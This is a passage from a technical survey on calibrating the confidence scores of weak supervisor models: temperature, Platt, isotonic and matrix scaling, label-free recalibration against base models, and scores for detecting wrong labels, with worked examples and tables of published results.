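*Histogram binning* divides the checked labels into groups by confidence and replaces each score with its group's accuracy. It can correct patterns that temperature scaling can't, such as a cluster of mistakes at the highest confidences. But estimating an accuracy near 0.80 to within five points takes about 250 checked labels in that group. With only 40 in each of the five groups, there is about one chance in eight that a group with 70% true accuracy looks better than one with 80%, and binning would then rank them in the wrong order. Binning also gives every label in a group the same score, so a filter can't choose among them.

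*Isotonic regression* chooses the groups from the data so that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. It sorts the checked labels by confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with lower confidence has higher accuracy. If the five groups had measured accuracies of 0.50, 0.65, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, it would merge the second and third into one group at 0.625. Merging never reverses the order of two labels, but it creates ties, which in this example would lower the supervisor's AUROC from 0.690 to 0.681.

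Recalibration is hardest at the ends of the score range. If all scores are distinct and the most confident checked label is right, isotonic regression assigns a confidence of exactly 1 to the top of the range, even if many new labels there are wrong. *Beyond ECE* (2026) recalibrated the scores of tree-based classifiers on 15 datasets and used a measure designed to detect risky overconfidence. By that measure, the scores were risky on six datasets before recalibration, 11 after isotonic regression and three after Platt scaling.

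A lower ECE can hide this problem. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling (0.032 against 0.039) but a higher average log loss (0.113 against 0.104), a pattern that a few very confident mistakes would produce. Isotonic regression can still be the better choice when scores have an unusual distribution. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found that it was the best correction for four of five models that predict which telephone customers will leave. Temperature scaling failed there because training with class weights had pushed the scores into two clusters.

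A developer can't judge either method on the labels used to fit it. Fitting sets each group's corrected confidence to its measured accuracy, so the ECE on those labels is zero if the bins are the same groups.

### Corrections for several classes and kinds of example

A supervisor with several answer options may favour option A or often confuse two particular classes. *Matrix scaling* corrects such errors by replacing the logit vector $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a $K \times K$ matrix and $b$ contains one number per class. *Vector scaling* uses only the diagonal of $W$, so each class has its own multiplier and shift. *Dirichlet calibration* has the same form as matrix scaling but starts from log-probabilities and usually penalises large corrections.

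Temperature scaling fits one value regardless of the number of classes. Vector scaling fits 8 values with four classes and 200 with 100 classes, while matrix scaling fits 20 and 10,100. All three larger methods can also change the weak labels. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this linear form that never changes them.

*Input-dependent temperatures* let $T$ vary between examples, usually with a small model predicting it. Suppose a supervisor is overconfident on ethics questions and needs $T = 2$ there, but is well calibrated on sentiment. An ethics label at 0.941 falls to 0.80, while a sentiment label stays at 0.85 and now ranks higher. This can improve ranking even for yes-or-no labels, because it uses information that the original confidence doesn't contain. It can also make the ranking worse if the small model learns chance patterns in the checked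 sample. A developer would need enough checked labels of each kind to show that the difference in calibration is real.

### How well the corrections work

The classic comparison is by Guo and colleagues in 2017. These are the ECEs for one of their image classifiers and four text classifiers:

| Task | Labels used to fit | Before | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
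| Images, 100 classes | 5,000 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| News articles, 20 classes | 2,259 | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 0.055 | 0.091 |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 1,101 | 0.067 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 872 | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Reuters articles, 8 classes | 1,097 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.016 |

Temperature scaling removed over 90% of the calibration error on the images, but matrix scaling overfitted and made calibration worse. On two-class film reviews, the task most like a yes-or-no supervisor's, all the methods did about equally well, and chance could explain the small differences. The Reuters classifier was already well calibrated, and most corrections only added noise. Guo and colleagues also found that vector scaling gave nearly the same multiplier to every class, which suggests that the networks' overconfidence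 came mostly from the overall scale of their logits.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, supports part of this. It tested dozens of methods on about 1,800 combinations of model and dataset. Methods were scored mainly by the Brier score, so a method that reduced calibration error by making the predictions less informative gained nothing. Smooth corrections did better than binning, and general-purpose learners such as boosted trees weren't competitive. With many classes, methods designed for several classes did better than two-class methods applied to each class in turn. The data were tables and images, not text, so the results are only indirect evidence about language-model supervisors.

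For a yes-or-no supervisor and a few hundred checked labels, temperature scaling is the sensible default. Platt scaling fits one more parameter, which is worthwhile if yes and no answers have clearly different accuracy at the same confidence. Isotonic regression becomes a better option with about a thousand labels or more, provided the developer also checks the log loss on new labels.

### Calibrated confidence for cascading and data cleaning

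Hao and colleagues tested whether corrected confidence helps in deciding when to ask a larger model and in finding wrong labels in existing datasets. They fitted the corrections on half of each validation set and tested them on the other half. For an image classifier on ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.262 to 0.030. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Platt scaling reduced ECE from 0.183 to 0.090.

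The image classifier was probably underconfident. It is right about 90% of the time, so it can't be overconfident by more than about 0.10 on average, and most of the 0.262 error must have come from confidence that was too low. Requiring $T$ to be at least 1 would have blocked the correction.

In *cascading*, a small model answers first and passes some examples to a larger one. Hao and colleagues grouped examples by the small model's confidence, calculated how much higher the large model's corrected confidence was in each group, and kept the small model's answers where the difference was smallest. They summarized the results by the share of the accuracy gap between the models that the cascade recovered, averaged over all levels of cost. Random routing would score 0.5. With Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the choice of correction made little difference:

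| Correction | MMLU | Python problems | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | 0.701 | 0.661 | 0.749 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.701 | 0.677 | 0.759 |
| Platt scaling | 0.701 | 0.690 | 0.750 |

Corrected confidence did better than raw confidence on all five language datasets. A correction that keeps the scores in the same order can't change how the small model ranks its own answers, so the gain probably came from comparing two models, whose raw scores may be inflated by different amounts. A developer with only one supervisor wouldn't get that benefit.

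The data-cleaning experiment is closer to the problem of finding wrong weak labels. Hao and colleagues flagged a dataset's label as wrong if two models both disagreed with it and had high corrected confidence. They compared this with Confident Learning, an established method that calculates a separate confidence threshold for each class. On ImageNet, 66.5% of the labels that only their method flagged were errors according to human checkers, compared with 53.7% of those that only Confident Learning flagged. Their method also flagged many more (994 against 82). As they lowered the required confidence, the share of flagged labels that were wrong fell steadily.

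Those percentages are probably too high. The checkers saw the models' predictions and were told to mark the dataset's label as wrong if they could confirm a model's answer but couldn't judge the label. The listed error types also include pictures of several objects where the label names only one. For MMLU, another language model did the checking instead of people.

The method also requires at least one model besides the weak supervisor, because the supervisor's prediction always matches its own label. Hao and colleagues note that the method works better when the models' errors are more independent, but small supervisors trained on the same few hundred trusted labels may make many of the same mistakes.

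### Questions on which people disagree

The trusted answer to an ambiguous question may be a majority vote, as with preference labels, and this affects the fitted temperature. Suppose 70% of people would answer "yes" to each of 100 questions, and a supervisor labels them all "yes" with confidence 0.845. If the trusted answers are majority votes, every label is right, so minimizing the log loss pushes the temperature towards zero. If each trusted answer instead comes from one randomly chosen person, about 70 labels are right and the best temperature is about 2, which lowers the confidence to 0.70.

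Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, measured this effect with two datasets that have many human answers per example. CIFAR-10H has about 51 annotations for each of 10,000 small images, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, where people judged whether one sentence follows from the other. They fitted temperatures on half of each dataset. On the other half, they calculated ECE against randomly drawn human answers:

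| Model and dataset | Before | Fitted to majority votes | Fitted to all votes | Fitted to one random vote each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| ViT-B/16, images | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| RoBERTa-large, sentences | 0.278 | 0.106 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| DeBERTa-v3, sentences | 0.360 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.032 |

For ResNet-50, the fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority votes and 3.18 with all votes. One randomly chosen annotation per example worked as well as the full set, because log loss is a proper scoring rule. About 250 images were enough to bring ECE below 0.02. The lower temperature therefore comes from taking the majority vote, not from having only one answer per example.

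More flexible corrections didn't help when they were fitted to majority votes. On ChaosNLI with RoBERTa-large, Dirichlet calibration had an ECE of 0.116 and an input-dependent temperature had an ECE of 0.114. Both were slightly worse than a single temperature. The same was true on two sets of skin images, although the annotations there were simulated from known rates of disagreement between doctors.

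If only majority votes are available, Tao, Luo and colleagues suggest smoothing them before fitting the temperature. The amount of smoothing is the average of one minus the model's probability for the majority answer. With two classes and an average of 0.20, the target becomes 0.90 and 0.10. Smoothing reduced RoBERTa-large's ECE from 0.106 to 0.042. But the average also rises when the model is wrong, so it doesn't measure disagreement alone. In one of the skin-image tests, smoothing set the temperature too high (3.98 instead of 2.68) and reduced ECE only from 0.170 to 0.155.

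Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, asked whether the problem grows with model size. The study tested three sizes of image network on CIFAR-10H and three sizes of language model on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. It calculated how much worse the Brier score was, against the full spread of human answers, when the temperature came from single answers. The difference was positive in all nine cases:

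| Data | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| ChaosNLI, first part | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.053 |
| ChaosNLI, second part | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.074 |

Isotonic regression gave similar differences, from 0.002 to 0.136, so the problem isn't specific to temperature scaling.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size. The difference grew with size on the first part of ChaosNLI but shrank on the second, where all three models were right only 50% to 53% of the time. On the first part, the smallest model was right 75% of the time and the largest 53%, so the models differed in accuracy as well as size. The increase from 0.050 to 0.053 is also smaller than the variation between training runs.

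The language differences may also be inflated. Dogah fitted the two temperatures on different examples and with different losses, and chose the one for the spread of answers by minimizing the same Brier score that the study reports. Tao, Luo and colleagues used the same examples and loss for both temperatures, and their Brier differences on ChaosNLI were only 0.017 and 0.020.

The developer should fit the temperature to individual annotators' answers if the student should reproduce the spread of human opinion, as with soft preference labels, and to majority votes if the majority answer counts as correct. With yes-or-no labels, this choice changes the temperature, but a filter that keeps a fixed fraction of the labels will keep the same ones.

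## Recalibrating without labels from the target task

The corrections in the previous section need checked labels for the data that the supervisor will label. But developers use weak supervision because such labels are scarce, and the trusted labels they have often come from an older task or from questions that people find easy. They can fit a temperature on those labels and reuse it on the target task, which works only if the supervisor is about equally overconfident on both. Or they can use a label-free method, which replaces the labels with another signal, usually a second model's probabilities. Without labels, they can't check whether that signal is reliable on the target task.

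### Temperatures fitted on easier questions

Suppose a developer corrects the overconfident supervisor from the earlier examples with $T = 2$, the best temperature for the task it was checked on. The supervisor then labels a harder task. Its stated confidence is spread over the same five values, but its accuracy rises only from 50% to 70%:

| Stated confidence | Confidence at $T = 2$ | Accuracy, easy task | Accuracy, hard task | Remaining gap, hard task |
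|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.692 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.845 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.941 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.988 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Average 0.793 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The borrowed temperature reduces the expected calibration error (ECE) on the hard task from 0.193 to 0.100, but it is still too low, since the best temperature for that task would be about 4.8. Going by the corrected scores, 3,000 of 10,000 labels should be wrong, but 4,000 are. Similarly, 85% of the labels scored 0.80 or above should be correct, but only 67.5% are. A borrowed temperature can also be too high. Using 4.8 on the easy task would leave the supervisor underconfident by about 0.10.

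*Distribution shift* is a change in the data between fitting a correction and using it. In the best-known early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well on data like the validation set but much less well as the shift grew.

Language models have the same problem. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures for an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on four question-answering datasets and applied each temperature to the other datasets. ECE averaged 0.063 when the temperature was fitted on the same dataset. Using a temperature from another dataset raised ECE by 0.089 on average, which Tan and colleagues attribute to differences in accuracy between the datasets. But uncorrected confidence had an average ECE of 0.38, so a temperature from another dataset was probably still much better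 than none.

### Fitting a temperature to the base model

Base models are often better calibrated than the chat models built from them. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore fit a temperature that minimizes the KL divergence between the chat model's probabilities and the base model's, using only questions on which the two models choose the same answer.

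Questions on which the models disagree would push the temperature too high. Suppose the chat model answers "yes" with confidence 0.941, while the base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40. No temperature can lower the chat model's confidence in its own answer below 0.50, so the best temperature for this question is infinite. If one question in five is like this, and the base model gives the chat model's answer 0.80 on the other four, the best overall temperature rises from 2 to 2.9 and the chat model's confidence falls to 0.72. That is probably too low, because the base model's 0.40 is an average over all the questions on which it is similarly unsure, and a more accurate chat model is likely to be right on more than 40% of those where it chooses "yes".

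Leaving those questions out avoids this problem, but it assumes that a temperature suited to questions where the models agree also suits questions where they disagree. Labels are often doubtful where the models disagree, so their corrected confidence may still be too high.

On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 subjects. For four chat models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, average ECE fell from 0.129–0.237 to 0.078–0.095. Temperature scaling with labels gave 0.084–0.097, but it used only about 27 labelled questions per subject, so the result shows only that the label-free method can match a very small checked sample. The test sets averaged about 250 questions per subject, so chance may explain much of the remaining ECE.

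The reference can also come from a different family of models. Luo and colleagues used three small base models to recalibrate GPT-4o on medical exam questions, which reduced its ECE from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080. The best-calibrated base model gave the best result.

### Scoring answers with the base model

Tan and colleagues give the base model the question and the chat model's answer, and use the average probability it assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. They don't fit a temperature. The method takes one extra pass through the base model per label and generates no text. A second version uses less compute by learning a linear map from the chat model's final-layer activations to the base model's. After training, the only part of the base model it uses is the output layer.

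Across three chat models and five datasets, scoring answers with the base model reduced average ECE from 0.37 to 0.16, and the version that needs less compute reduced it to 0.19. But the results varied greatly between datasets. For the Llama model on two question-answering datasets, base-model scoring cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on TriviaQA but only from 0.526 to 0.296 on SQuAD, where temperature scaling with labels reached 0.091. A developer who checked the method only on TriviaQA would have trusted it far too much on SQuAD.

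Base-model scores, unlike a temperature, can substantially change which labels a filter keeps. On MMLU, base-model scoring and the method from Luo and colleagues gave the Llama model similar ECEs (0.038 and 0.047), but base-model scoring had the lower Brier score (0.147 against 0.180). Its scores were therefore probably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, base-model scoring had no such advantage over labelled temperature scaling, with Brier scores of 0.172 and 0.170 respectively.

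Both papers also report higher accuracy among answers above fixed confidence thresholds. This is weak evidence of better ranking, because lowering an overconfident model's scores leaves fewer answers above each threshold.

### Mutual calibration

*Calibration without Ground Truth* looks for contradictions between two models' predictions. The *primary* model is more accurate but badly calibrated, and the *reference* model is less accurate but assumed to be calibrated. The two are *mutually calibrated* if some possible set of outcomes would make both models' actual predictions calibrated.

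In the paper's example, two models predict whether investments will double in value. The primary model gives a probability of 10% for half of them (group A) and 70% for the rest (group B), which implies that 40% will double overall. The reference model gives 50% for every investment. They can't both be calibrated, because the overall rate can't be both 40% and 50%.

If the reference is right, the true rates $a$ and $b$ in the two groups must average 50%. The method moves the primary model's predictions to the nearest pair that meets this condition. When squared error measures the distance, that pair is 20% and 80%. The change reduces the average squared error by

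$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.1-a)^2-(0.2-a)^2\right]+\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.7-b)^2-(0.8-b)^2\right] = 0.1(a+b)-0.09.$$

Since $a + b = 1$, the reduction is exactly 0.01, whatever the separate rates are. In general, the method chooses, from all corrections consistent with a calibrated reference, the one closest to the primary model's original predictions. The paper proves that this reduces the expected loss whenever the two models are not mutually calibrated. If they are, no correction can be guaranteed to help.

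The primary model can still be miscalibrated after a guaranteed improvement. If the true rates are 50% in both groups, its corrected predictions of 20% and 80% are each off by 30 percentage points. If it had predicted 20% and 80% from the start, the method would have detected no contradiction and changed nothing.

The guarantee also depends on the reference. If 40% of the investments double, then $a + b = 0.8$ and the correction increases the squared error by 0.01. The correction helps only if more than 45% of them double. The paper gives a version of the guarantee for imperfect references, in which the guaranteed gain shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows.

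The researchers tested the method on three pairs of base and chat models with about 8 billion parameters each, using the base model as the reference. They learned the correction from the models' answers and confidence on unlabelled questions. Afterwards, the chat model could use it without the base model. These are the ECEs on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up part of MMLU, and CommonsenseQA, a commonsense test:

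| Model and test | Base model | Chat model | Temperature, with labels | Luo and colleagues | *Calibration without Ground Truth* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, MMLU-Redux | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.1, MMLU-Redux | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| Ministral 3, MMLU-Redux | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3, CommonsenseQA | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
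| Llama 3.1, CommonsenseQA | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
| Ministral 3, CommonsenseQA | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.057 |

Both label-free methods improved on the chat model in every row, but neither was consistently better. The temperature from Luo and colleagues worked much better for Llama, whose base model had unusually many low-confidence answers, and hardly helped Ministral on CommonsenseQA. A well-calibrated reference didn't guarantee a good result. Llama's base model had the lowest ECE on both tests, yet the new method left its chat model with the highest ECE.

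### Agreement between two answers

Base models may be poor references for models that reason before answering. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, report that base models' confidence was poorly calibrated in their tests. They instead use the reasoning model's agreement with itself. For each unlabelled question, they sample two answers, keep the first one's confidence score, and record whether the second answer matches. They then fit isotonic regression to predict a match from the score. If 70 of 100 answers with a score near 0.95 have a matching second answer, their corrected confidence is about 0.70. Once the regression is fitted, each new question needs only one sampled answer.

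Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, this reduced the average ECE of token probabilities from 0.197 to 0.069, using 400 unlabelled questions per dataset. A version trained on correct answers reached 0.051. The nine models included Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, about the size of a typical weak supervisor. The correction did not improve ranking. The average AUROC was 0.655 before it and 0.647 after.

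The method assumes that a supervisor's sampled answers are right about as often as they match each other. If the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, its answers will all match and it will stay overconfident. The method also can't correct a supervisor that answers without reasoning. If such a supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.941, a second sample will also be "yes" 94.1% of the time, so the corrected confidence is the same as the original.

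Distribution shift also hurts corrections fitted this way. When Zollo and colleagues transferred them between two sets of mathematics problems, average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of uncorrected token probabilities. Transferring a correction between question-answering datasets still helped, reducing ECE from 0.290 to 0.180. A second version, which learned a new confidence score from the model's activations, did better under both shifts, with ECEs of 0.095 and 0.157.

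### Labels with known error rates

A developer may also have imperfect labels from another source, such as annotators. Suppose the annotators give the wrong answer to a random 10% of yes-or-no questions. If the supervisor's label is right with probability $a$, it matches the annotators' answer with probability $0.9a + 0.1(1-a)$. A match rate of 74% therefore means that 80% of the supervisor's labels are right.

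Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, extend this kind of correction to several types of incomplete labels. Their target is *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within many subgroups at once. One of their cases has a sample of known "yes" examples and a larger unlabelled set. Suppose 40% of all examples are really "yes", and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of about 0.90 for half of the known "yes" examples and a quarter of the unlabelled ones. The share of "yes" examples in that group is then

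$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.50}{0.25} = 0.80,$$

so the supervisor is overconfident there by 0.10. The method can also work from two unlabelled sets if the developer knows what share of each is "yes". Futami and Ishida report that estimates from such data can track those from clean labels, and that they can be used to improve calibration.

The known rates must be accurate. If 45% of examples were "yes" instead of 40%, the same calculation would give 0.90 and the supervisor would look perfectly calibrated. The known "yes" examples must also be typical of all "yes" examples, which is unlikely if people labelled only the easy ones. The supervisor's own weak labels can't serve as the imperfect labels, because it always agrees with them and its mistakes aren't random.

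### Whether a weak supervisor has a good reference

When a supervisor is fine-tuned from an open-weight model, the base model is usually the obvious reference. The developer can prompt the base model with a few examples and compare the two models' probabilities for each answer. The extra pass through a small model takes little compute when the supervisor labels the data only once.

However, the original model's confidence is a useful reference only if fine-tuning changed the supervisor's confidence much more than its accuracy. This was true in *Bridging the Confidence Gap*, where Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted an image classifier to each test image and fitted a temperature to match the classifier's original confidence. Adaptation raised average accuracy only from 64.0% to 65.2%, but it raised ECE from 0.043 to 0.113. The temperature brought ECE back to 0.043.

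Fine-tuning may make a weak supervisor much more accurate than its base model, and matching the base model's confidence would then leave the supervisor underconfident. Suppose fine-tuning raises accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 55% to 80%, and the base model is perfectly calibrated with an average confidence of 0.55. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 53% of questions, and 83% of those shared answers are right. Matching would lower the supervisor's confidence on these questions to about 0.55, which is 28 points too low. Using the base model to score all of the supervisor's labels would give an average confidence of about 0.50, even though 80% of the labels are right.

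Low agreement between the base model and the supervisor is a useful warning, and measuring it requires no ground-truth labels. If the two models give the same answer to 95% of questions, their accuracies can differ by at most five points. If they agree on only 53%, a developer shouldn't assume that the base model's confidence applies to the supervisor's labels.

High agreement between the two models still can't show that the base model is calibrated on the new task. Their outputs would be the same whichever answers were right, so no calculation on those outputs alone can show whether the base model is calibrated. Good calibration on another task doesn't guarantee it either. Ministral's base model had an ECE of 0.053 on MMLU-Redux but 0.135 on CommonsenseQA.

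### What to do with 0, 50 or 500 checked labels

Without any checked labels from the target task, the safest way to use confidence is to keep a fixed fraction of the labels, the most confident ones, which needs no correction. A developer who also has to estimate how many labels are wrong can try a temperature borrowed from the most similar labelled task and, if the models agree on most labels, another fitted to the base model. If these temperatures were 2 and 4.8 for the supervisor in this section's table, the estimates would be about 3,000 and 4,000 wrong labels out of 10,000. The developer should report both estimates, but the true number could lie outside that range.

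Fifty checked labels are more useful for testing a correction than for fitting one. With them, a developer can measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy to within about 0.12 to 0.14, which is enough to reveal a very bad correction. But the test would detect only about three times in ten a gap of 0.10, which is what the borrowed temperature left on the hard task. If the developer fitted a new temperature to 50 labels from the original task, where the best value is 2, it would usually fall between about 1.2 and 5.6. At the upper end, ECE would be about 0.12, worse than the uncorrected 0.093. A sensible compromise is to keep the borrowed or label-free temperature unless the 50 labels are clearly inconsistent with it.

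With 500 checked labels, the developer should fit an ordinary temperature to the target task. For the same supervisor, the fitted temperature would usually be between about 1.7 and 2.5, giving a true ECE of about 0.03 or less. In 11 of the 12 tests by Tan and colleagues on questions without answer options, temperature scaling with labels had a lower ECE than base-model scoring. The base model's scores may still be worth computing, because 500 labels are also enough to compare roughly how well each score ranks right labels above wrong ones.

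## Scores that may find wrong labels better than maximum probability

Temperature scaling doesn't change how a yes-or-no supervisor's confidence ranks its labels, so finding more of the wrong ones requires a different score. Researchers have proposed many, mostly for image classifiers with ten or more classes. With only two classes, several of these scores rank the labels exactly as maximum softmax probability does. The rest use the size of the logits, the supervisor's hidden states or extra trusted answers, and few of them have reliably outperformed maximum softmax probability on data like the classifier's training set.

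### The baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, made the maximum softmax probability the standard baseline for *misclassification detection*, which means ranking a classifier's predictions so that the wrong ones come last. One of their classifiers judged film reviews as positive or negative and was wrong 11.9% of the time. Its wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.74, so the probabilities were misleading if taken literally, but ranking by them still gave an AUROC of 0.82. A classifier that sorted messages into 15 newsgroup topics had an AUROC of 0.89.

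### Other scores from the same outputs

Write $p_{(1)} \ge p_{(2)} \ge \dots$ for the class probabilities in descending order and $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$ for the logits. The main alternatives, with signs chosen so that higher means more confident, are:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ |
| Logit margin | $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$ |
| Negative entropy | $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ |
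| Negative Gini index | $\sum_k p_k^2 - 1$ |
| Maximum logit | $z_{(1)}$ |
| Negative energy | $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ |

The margins compare the chosen label with the next most likely one, while entropy and the Gini index measure how widely the probability is spread over all the classes. *DOCTOR* (2021) proposed two scores for detecting misclassification. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) points out that one is equivalent to the Gini index and the other to the maximum probability.

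The maximum logit and the energy also depend on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the softmax. The two scores are closely related because $\log \sum_k e^{z_k} = z_{(1)} - \log p_{(1)}$. When the classifier is confident, the last term is close to zero and the two scores are nearly equal.

### Why most of them are equivalent for yes-or-no labels

With two classes, the probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, where $p$ is the maximum and is at least one half. The first four scores then depend only on $p$:

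$$p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} = 2p-1, \qquad z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\sum_k p_k \log p_k = p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p), \qquad \sum_k p_k^2 - 1 = -2p(1-p)$$

The two margins clearly rise with $p$. The negative entropy has slope $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the negative Gini index has slope $4p-2$, and both slopes are positive whenever $p$ is above one half. All four scores therefore put the labels in the same order as $p$. For the overconfident supervisor from the earlier examples, they are:

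| Maximum probability | Probability margin | Logit margin | Negative entropy | Negative Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.693 | −0.500 |
| 0.692 | 0.38 | 0.81 | −0.617 | −0.426 |
| 0.845 | 0.69 | 1.69 | −0.432 | −0.262 |
| 0.941 | 0.88 | 2.77 | −0.224 | −0.111 |
| 0.988 | 0.98 | 4.39 | −0.066 | −0.024 |

Every column has an AUROC of 0.69, so a developer with yes-or-no labels gains nothing by testing these scores against each other.

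In practice, the maximum probability and the logit margin differ only in rounding. The softmax returns exactly 1 once the two logits differ by about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, or about 8 in 16-bit, so all labels beyond that point are tied. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reports that a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.693 with 16-bit numbers. The logit margin avoids this problem, so it's better to store.

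Even with two classes, the maximum logit and the energy can rank labels differently from maximum probability. Suppose one label has logits (5, 3) and another has (2, −0.5). The second has the higher confidence (0.92 against 0.88), but the first has the higher maximum logit (5 against 2) and negative energy (5.13 against 2.08). It isn't obvious why this order should be better. Adding the same number to both logits changes neither the probabilities nor the cross-entropy loss, so training doesn't directly raise the shared part of the logits on examples that the model gets right. Subtracting the average of the two logits removes the shared part and makes the maximum logit half the logit margin, which gives the same order as maximum probability.

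### Three or more classes

With more classes, the scores can disagree. Suppose a supervisor gives one example probabilities of (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and another (0.55, 0.44, 0.01):

| Probabilities | Maximum | Probability margin | Negative entropy | Negative Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.950 | −0.560 |
| (0.55, 0.44, 0.01) | 0.55 | 0.11 | −0.736 | −0.504 |

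The maximum and the margin rank the first example as more confident. Entropy and the Gini index rank the second as more confident, because one of its classes has almost no probability. If the probabilities are correct, the first label is right 60% of the time and the second 55%, so the maximum gives the right order for filtering. Filtering depends only on whether the chosen label is right, so uncertainty about which other class comes second doesn't matter.

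*Know When to Abstain* (2025) states that if, for every input, the maximum probability equals the chance that the label is right, no other score can select labels better. This condition is much stronger than ordinary calibration. The supervisor that assigns 0.70 to every label is calibrated on average, yet almost any score related to correctness would select labels better than its confidence does. A better score is possible whenever the supervisor is more reliable on some examples than on others with the same confidence.

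### Hidden states and learned predictors

A supervisor's *hidden state* is the list of numbers that its last layers compute from an example, and it contains much more information than two logits. One way to use it is to measure how far an example lies from the training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this with the average hidden state $\mu_k$ of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how widely the examples spread around those averages:

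$$\text{score} = -\min_k\, (h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_k)$$

Another way is to train a second model to predict whether each label is right. The simplest such model is a *linear probe*, which fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ is close to 1 for right labels and close to 0 for wrong ones. The small network that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used to score weak labels is another example.

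*ConfidNet*, a method from 2019, predicts the *true-class probability*, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer. For a yes-or-no label with confidence 0.941, this is 0.941 if the label is right and 0.059 if it is wrong, so the exact value would separate right labels from wrong ones perfectly. The value is unknown for unchecked labels, so ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate it from the classifier's internal features.

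A learned predictor has to be trained on some wrong labels, and a supervisor makes few mistakes on its own training examples, so the developer has to use held-out trusted answers. A checked sample of 200 labels at 70% accuracy contains only 60 errors, while a small language model's hidden state may contain about 2,000 numbers. With that many numbers, a linear probe can nearly always separate the right labels from the wrong ones perfectly in the sample, even if the hidden states are unrelated to correctness. The developer should therefore penalize large weights and test the probe only on labels it wasn't fitted to.

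### Risk–coverage curves

To compare scores at every possible cut-off, researchers use the risk–coverage curve. For the overconfident supervisor, the points on the curve are in the fourth column:

| Coverage | Lowest confidence kept | Wrong labels kept | Share of kept labels that are wrong | Wrong labels kept, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.988 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.941 | 600 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
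| 0.6 | 0.845 | 1,200 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.692 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The *area under the risk–coverage curve* (AURC) averages the error rate of the kept labels over all levels of coverage. If $R_i$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident of $N$ labels, then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i.$$

Lower is better. With tied labels in random order, the AURC here is 0.183. Random ranking would give 0.30 and perfect ranking 0.050.

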